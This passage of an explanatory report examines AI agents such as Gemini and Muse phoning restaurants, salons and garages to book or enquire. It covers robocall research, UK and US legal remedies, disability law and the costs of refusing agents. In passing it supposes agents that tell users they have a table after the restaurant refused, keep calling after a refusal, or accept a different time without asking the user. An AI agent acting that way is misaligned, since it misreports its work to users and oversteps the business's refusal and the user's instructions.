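| Prasad and colleagues, first study | Up to 66,606 lines over 11 months | 1.48 million | 83% of calls came during local working hours |
| Prasad and colleagues, SnorCall | 23 months | More than a million collected, 232,723 of them analysed | Software can extract leads from what callers say |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2024 study | Two honeypots, one running for five years | About 3 million recordings | Some callers hang up unless somebody talks to them |
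| Altwlkany and colleagues | About 12,000 US lines and 102,000 elsewhere, June 2025 to February 2026, with breaks | 8.7 million | Scams about Google business listings were among the most common US scripts |

The Google scams matter most to shop owners. Altwlkany and colleagues grouped similar US messages, and two of the three largest groups, containing nearly 11% of all grouped messages, were about Google business listings. An owner who hears that her listing is in trouble therefore has reason to be suspicious.

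The first study also tested the common advice not to answer unknown callers because answering invites more calls. The researchers left 3,000 lines unanswered for six weeks, then answered every call for another six. The average fell from 0.103 to 0.094 calls per line per day, a difference that could easily be chance. They found no evidence that answering brings more calls. But all 3,000 lines switched at once, so a general fall in robocalls during those weeks could have hidden a small increase caused by answering.

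Altwlkany and colleagues found that answering calls greatly reduced their number, sometimes by a factor of ten. But their honeypot answered with a message that the number was out of service and the call was being recorded, which a restaurant, for example, couldn't play to its customers. Neither study tested what happens when an employee answers and talks, but the results are still somewhat reassuring for a business that has to answer its phone.

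A honeypot can also record more if it replies to callers. In the 2024 study, one caller asked, "Is the owner in?" and hung up after six seconds of silence. When a second honeypot played friendly replies, the caller repeated the question, named the company it claimed to represent and said it would send an email. A silent honeypot will therefore miss much of what a conversational AI caller would say. The researchers expect generative AI to make interactive calls more common.

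Another limitation of unused numbers is that nobody advertises them, so they attract callers who dial at random or buy lists of numbers. Gemini finds a garage on Google Maps and would have no reason to ring an unused number, and neither would a seller who takes restaurant numbers from a directory. Honeypots could therefore record no booking calls while real restaurants received dozens a day.

Measuring those calls would require working businesses to take part. Researchers could ask a few hundred garages, salons and restaurants to log every call for a month, including whether the caller was an AI and what it wanted. They would have to protect customers' privacy, and busy employees would miss some calls. We would still learn more about AI booking calls from these rough logs than from another ten million calls to unused numbers.

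### Whether a British business can complain

In Britain, a company can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about unlawful marketing calls. Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the marketing-call regulations, including a company, can also claim compensation in court. But these rules cover only marketing, so Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur, would need other grounds to complain about the booking bot.

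Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, may be able to help. Under the Communications Act 2003, it can act against anyone who persistently misuses a phone network in a way that causes unnecessary annoyance or inconvenience. This power isn't limited to marketing calls or calls to consumers, and the maximum penalty is £2 million. A single call to book a table wouldn't qualify, but a platform that kept calling for different customers after the restaurant had refused its calls might. The platform would argue that it needed to make each call to book that customer's table.

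The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a less natural choice because its consumer powers protect people who buy things for themselves, and a restaurant answering its business phone isn't a consumer. The restaurant can still send the CMA evidence, for example that an agent keeps telling users they have a table after the restaurant has turned them down. The CMA could then act to protect those users, but it doesn't settle individual disputes.

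If the agent records an employee's voice, the recording is her personal data, so unlike her employer, she has the right to complain to the company responsible and then to the ICO. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the company must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days. She may get a reply sooner than the restaurant that was left with an empty table.

### What to write down

A useful report lets a stranger find the call and understand what was wrong with it. For example, a restaurant might write: "On Tuesday, December 1, 2026, at 7:42 p.m. Eastern time, an AI voice called our landline, 555-0142, from 555-0199. It said it was calling for a customer through a named app. Our manager told it not to call us again for any customer. It called again on Thursday at 8:05 p.m. We have a recording of the second call."

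| Detail | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Exact time, with time zone | Phone companies need it to find the call in their records |
| Number shown | It identifies an honest caller, and helps to locate a dishonest caller's records even if it is false |
| Number called | The legal protection depends on the line, and many businesses have several |
| Platform and customer named | The platform can look up the request and stop further calls |
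| Recording or transcript | It shows what the caller wanted and how it introduced itself |
| Words of the refusal, and the date | They show what the caller knew when it rang again |

The employee may have to ask for some of this. Asking "Which company's software are you, and who are you calling for?" is usually enough. If the caller offers a callback number, the employee should write that down too, because a fraudster can fake the number on the display but needs a working number if he wants victims to ring him. She shouldn't ring it, or stay on the line just to gather evidence while customers are waiting.

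Federal law lets one person on a call record it, but some states require everyone's agreement. In those states, the employee should say that she is recording. If she can't record, she should write down the caller's words immediately. The business should also keep the original voicemail or audio file and send a copy, since a court may want to check that nobody has edited it.

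## Whether a business may refuse a customer's AI agent

A restaurant that tells Google to stop calling also turns away the diners who asked Google to call. Some people see nothing wrong with this, since nobody is obliged to talk to a machine. Others think the machine is the customer's way of getting in touch, so refusing it is much like hanging up on the customer.

### The agent as a delegate

Businesses have long taken calls from people acting for someone else, such as secretaries booking lunches and grown children arranging their parents' appointments. Faisal quotes Kimberley Coke, a concierge whom celebrities pay to book restaurant tables, which she does entirely by phone or WhatsApp. A restaurant that takes Coke's calls but refuses Gemini's favours diners who can afford a concierge.

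A blanket opt-out may also lose the owner more business than she notices, because some of the diners it turns away will eat somewhere else instead of phoning her themselves.

The comparison with Coke has limits, though. If her clients kept failing to turn up, restaurants would stop finding tables for her. A personal AI agent calls on behalf of thousands of strangers, so a restaurant learns little about one diner from how the last one behaved. Also, anyone may appoint an agent, but that doesn't generally oblige others, including businesses, to deal with the agent.

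British regulators haven't changed that. When Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that personal AI agents could save people time and make products and services easier to reach. The duties it described fall on the companies that supply agents, which must explain the risks to users and let them control how much the agent does on its own. Business Quarter notes that the rules create no specific new obligations for restaurants that get automated enquiries.

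### People who can't easily use the phone

Some customers cannot easily make the call themselves. In its 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls, the FCC suggested exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the TCPA's consent and identification requirements when they call with an artificial voice. According to the Federal Register notice, the exemption would cover any technology that helps them communicate by phone, whether or not it uses AI.

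Congress requires the FCC to specify in any such exemption who may call, whom they may call and how often. The FCC's terms were generous. Callers wouldn't have to prove a disability, because the agency thought this could be burdensome and intrusive and saw no reason yet to expect abuse. They could call anyone, as long as the call contained no advertising or telemarketing. They could also make any number of calls, because under a limit a disabled person would have to count her calls and might lose basic access to the phone.

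However, the FCC had in mind calls where the disabled person is "present and communicating". That clearly describes someone who types her words for a synthetic voice to speak. It probably doesn't describe a deaf customer who asks Gemini to book a haircut and then puts her phone away, although she may need the help just as much. The proposal also leaves out people with other difficulties, such as severe anxiety about phone calls, though the FCC asked whether to cover more disabilities.

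The exemption would protect the caller from liability, but it wouldn't oblige a salon to take the call. Calls to the salon's ordinary landline already need no consent, so for those the exemption would mainly free the caller from having to identify herself. It would matter more for calls to the owner's mobile, where a booking call in an artificial voice needs consent.

### Refusing a disabled customer's agent

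Suppose a customer with a severe stammer asks Gemini to book a haircut. The salon takes appointments only by phone, and the receptionist hangs up when she hears that the caller is an AI.

An American business can generally refuse customers for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, including their use of an AI agent. But it can't refuse them because of a disability, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. Taking a two-minute call from Gemini would hardly alter what a salon offers, but whether the customer needs the salon to take that call is less clear. If she could book by text message or email, the salon could argue that she already had another way to book.

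The ADA's regulations also require businesses to treat relay calls, in which an operator speaks for a deaf or speech-disabled person, like other calls. The customer could argue that Gemini does the same job. The salon could answer that a relay operator conveys what the customer is saying at that moment, whereas Gemini generates its own words and may accept a different time without asking her. No court seems to have decided between these arguments. A customer who sued under this part of the ADA could win a court order and legal fees, but no damages.

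Tom Loosemore, who helps organisations prepare their services for AI agents, raised the same issue in Britain in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026). He asked who could say that it wasn't a "reasonable adjustment" for a legitimate customer to have Muse call a service on their behalf. The phrase comes from British equality law. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make these adjustments where disabled people would otherwise face a substantial disadvantage, and to plan for them before a particular customer asks.

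A blanket ban on agents therefore looks risky for a British business that takes bookings only by phone, but much safer for one with a website or text line that disabled customers can use. What is reasonable also depends on cost and resources, so a large hospital might have to accept an agent when a barber with two chairs wouldn't. These are predictions, since the courts don't seem to have considered a personal AI agent under the Act.

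Loosemore also feared that people would try to take advantage, and hoped nobody would weaponise the Act. He thought services probably had a few years before such agents became mainstream. Muse launched in Britain eight days later, though Meta had announced phone calls only to US businesses.

If the salon has told Google never to call, Gemini may decline a disabled customer's request before dialling, and the salon never finds out that the customer wanted an appointment. Google could reduce this risk by offering to text or email the salon instead.

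### The argument from cost

An agent saves the customer time on the phone, but an employee still has to spend time on the call. Critics of booking agents say robocall law exists to stop callers from shifting the burden of a call onto the people they phone in this way.

That is only partly right as history. It fits the TCPA's restrictions on junk faxes, which used up the recipient's paper and toner. It also fits the rule that the FCC may exempt calls to mobiles from the consent requirement only if the called party isn't charged. The FCC has interpreted that rule to mean that exempted calls can't use up the recipient's allotted minutes. But when Congress explained in 1991 why it was restricting automated voice calls, it wrote mainly about nuisance and privacy. It also mentioned complaints from businesses that the calls interfered with commerce, which is closer to a receptionist's lost time.

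The cost of agents' calls also depends on how full the restaurant is. Suppose a restaurant gets 100 three-minute calls from agents and pays the employee who answers them $20 an hour, or $100 in total. Thirty of the calls lead to bookings. Twenty of the parties that booked turn up and ten don't. Each party that turns up earns the restaurant $40 before the cost of answering the phone.

| | Half-empty restaurant | Full restaurant |
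|---|---|---|
| Staff time | −$100 | −$100 |
| Twenty parties that turn up | +$800 | $0, because other diners would have taken the tables |
| Ten parties that don't | $0, because the tables would have stayed empty | −$400 |
| Total | +$700 | −$500 |

In this example, dropped bookings cost the full restaurant four times as much as the phone calls. Staff time would matter more if the calls came during dinner and kept human diners from getting through.

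The evidence on dropped bookings mostly concerns resellers. New York passed a law against selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement. The state's restaurant trade group supported it because the practice increased no-shows, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Companies had apparently used bots to book tables in bulk and then failed to sell them all. A diner's own agent has no tables to sell, but it could make it easy to book three restaurants and choose between them on the night. One New York restaurateur says that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled.

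### Resy's ban on bots

Resy's ban on bots is already in force, but it applies to online bookings, not phone calls. According to Faisal, sources at Resy said the company had to ban several accounts that used bots to book tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a sought-after restaurant in New York.

The ban affects ordinary diners as well as resellers. JC Bahr-de Stefano, a venture capital investor, had an AI tool watch Resy for a table at the same restaurant, according to *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026). At one point the tool was sending about 200 requests an hour, far more than a person would make on a customer's behalf, and Resy temporarily suspended the account.

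Resy says it blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2025. A single tool that keeps refreshing a page could account for thousands of those instances, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were using bots. Resy also advertises a 90% reduction in no-shows. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how much Resy gains by refusing diners' own agents, because the company also acts against resellers.

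Companies outside the restaurant trade have also refused agents online. United Airlines bans unauthorised agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing accounts (Slashdot, *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers*, 2026). Delta blocks agents from buying tickets, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts (Owen, *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, 2026). Yelp allows agents that pay for its data licence.

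These refusals show that businesses can turn agents away in practice, but not all of their reasons apply to phone calls. United objects to agents having travellers' payment details and other credentials, which a salon doesn't need to book a haircut. Resy can argue that it is protecting other diners, because software can take a table online before a person has time to click. On the phone, an agent has to wait for someone to answer, like everyone else. A restaurant can instead object that the call, unlike a page refresh, takes up an employee's time.

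New York's law doesn't appear to give restaurants a veto over an agent that books one table for its own user. New York State Senate's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* (2025) defines a reservation service to include any internet service that arranges a table for a customer and doesn't belong to the restaurant, which seems to cover Gemini. But the law prohibits listing or selling reservations without a written agreement, and such an agent doesn't appear to do either. Jackson's *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (2026) raised the question for AI reservation apps in October. An app that advertises tables to the public is at greater legal risk than an agent that calls when a diner asks it to.

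### How much a booking call resembles telemarketing

People who want to restrict booking agents often compare them to telemarketers. The comparison works better for some of an agent's calls than for others:

| Question | AI sales call for card terminals | Agent booking a table | Agent asking ten garages for a tyre price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the call? | The seller | The diner, through a platform | The driver, through a platform |
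| Who profits? | The seller, if the pitch works | The diner and usually the restaurant | The driver and at most one garage |
| Is the caller selling anything? | Yes | No, the caller wants to buy | No, the caller may want to buy |
| Did the business invite the call by publishing its number? | Hardly | Mostly | Partly |

The platform's role complicates the first two answers. If someone only searches for a phone charger and Google offers to call nearby shops, the idea for the call came from Google. Meta charges for Muse's calls by subscription, so it gets paid whether or not the restaurant fills a table.

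The most disputed question is whether a business that publishes its phone number invites calls from AI agents. A diner's agent brings a restaurant the same business as the diner would. But the restaurant published its number when all callers had to spend their own time on the phone, so it reasonably expected a certain number of calls as well as a certain kind. Publishing the number seems to invite an agent's first call to book a table, but not the thirtieth call of the evening to ask how long the wait is.

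The comparison with telemarketing is weak when an AI agent calls to make a single booking, but fairly good when agents make price enquiries in bulk. A garage that answers ten such enquiries for every tyre it sells has much the same complaint as a household that gets ten sales calls, even though the garage's callers are possible customers.

### When a person makes the call

Any rule on agents also has to define which calls it covers, because a person may make the call on an agent's behalf. Koebler reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing human callers for its Muse AI agent. Meta had turned the option on by default for half its employees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*. It isn't clear how often people made the calls. A Meta spokesperson said the company would release the feature only with "the proper disclosures",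 but didn't specify whether businesses would get them.

A salon that answered one of these calls would have heard a human voice, though the customer had asked an AI agent for help. Whether a rule covered the call would depend on whether it was about the voice or about the service:

| Call | Would a rule on artificial voices apply? | Would a rule on calls made for a platform's users apply? |
|---|---|---|
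| Gemini books a table | Yes | Yes |
| A Meta contractor books a table for a Muse user | No | Yes |
| An AI voice sells card terminals | Yes | No |
| Google's software checks a shop's hours for its own listings | Yes | No |
| A customer types and her device speaks the words | Yes, unless the rule exempts her | No |

The TCPA's consent rules are mainly of the first kind. If Gemini calls a plumber's mobile to book a repair, the call requires the plumber's consent, but a human contractor could make the same call without it. The contractor would need consent if they sat silently and chose recorded clips to play, because the FCC has ruled that a live person who does this is still using a prerecorded voice.

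A business that doesn't want to talk to machines needs a rule against artificial voices. If it objects to the staff time that agents' calls take up, it needs a rule against calling services, whether they use machines or people, since a contractor's call takes just as long. That objection is weaker when a person makes the call, because Meta then has to pay for every minute and has a reason not to ring ten garages for one tyre. A rule against calling services also spares the customer who types her own words for a machine to speak, though a carelessly worded version could cover a hotel concierge who books a table for a guest.

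### Refusing some calls and accepting others

A business can accept some AI agents' calls and refuse others. The mildest restriction is to refuse only AI sales calls. That loses no customers, but it doesn't help a restaurant whose main problem is bookings from agents.

Limiting the hours would help more. A restaurant could accept agents' calls between three and five in the afternoon and keep the line free for people during dinner. Software can delay a call until three, so most customers would lose little. The exceptions are diners who want a table that evening or need to cancel one. The restaurant should probably take cancellations at any hour, because it may still be able to fill the table.

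A daily cap limits staff time more directly. With a cap of five, three-minute calls would take up to 15 minutes a day. But the cap might block a large booking, such as a table for twelve, if that call came sixth. If five platforms each applied a cap of five, the restaurant could still get 25 calls a day, so the platforms would need a shared count.

The business could also send agents to a web page. Muse already has dedicated connections to British companies such as Marks & Spencer and Currys, and uses a company's website if it has no connection, according to Faisal. Unlike Resy, OpenTable, another restaurant booking service, has become one of Meta's partners for Muse, Business Quarter reports. Web bookings don't take staff away from the dining room, but they expose the restaurant to tools that refresh pages and grab tables. In *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*,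 a guide on Resy's website, Kwok mentions booking fees and limits on reservations as ways to deal with this. A salon that takes appointments only by phone would have to set up online booking first.

A business can adopt any of these restrictions and still give disabled customers a way to reach it. It could answer texts or emails, or accept agents' calls at any time on behalf of people who can't easily use the phone. It could follow the FCC's proposal and not ask for proof. Some people would lie, but they would gain little if the exception only let their agent ask for a table and didn't move them up the waiting list.

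A small restaurant that relies on its phone would probably lose the fewest customers by limiting the hours when AI agents can call, with an exception for accessibility. A busy restaurant that already takes bookings online has more reason to send agents to its booking site. Both approaches need the cooperation of the platforms that place the calls, because a restaurant that has to answer each call to explain its policy saves very little time.

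### What evidence would help to choose

Business Quarter found no comprehensive figures on how much disruption agents cause in British hospitality. The CMA and other regulators have set up a form for people to describe their experience with agents, but it is aimed at the customers who use them. Customers could report that Muse booked the wrong day, but the form is less likely to show how many calls a restaurant took that led to nothing.

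A study should first measure whether agents' bookings are less reliable. If 10% of human callers fail to turn up, it would need about 700 bookings from people and 700 from agents to have a good chance of detecting a no-show rate of 15% for agents. One restaurant might need years to collect that many, but a booking service or a large platform could do it quickly. The study should compare bookings at the same restaurants, since agents may be more popular with diners who want tables that are hard to get.

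Researchers could test the restrictions by randomly assigning a few hundred restaurants to accept agents' calls at any time, accept them only in the afternoon, or send agents to a web page. After two months, the researchers could compare staff time, missed human callers and tables filled. If the afternoon-only restaurants filled as many tables as those accepting agents' calls at any time, and missed fewer human callers, there would be little reason to take agents' calls during dinner.

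The researchers should also ask customers what they did when the business refused their agent. If most rang the business themselves, it loses fewer customers by refusing agents than the delegate argument suggests. The researchers should report figures for disabled customers separately. A restaurant that refuses agents might lose only 2% of its bookings, but these could include those of nearly all the diners who can't use the phone.
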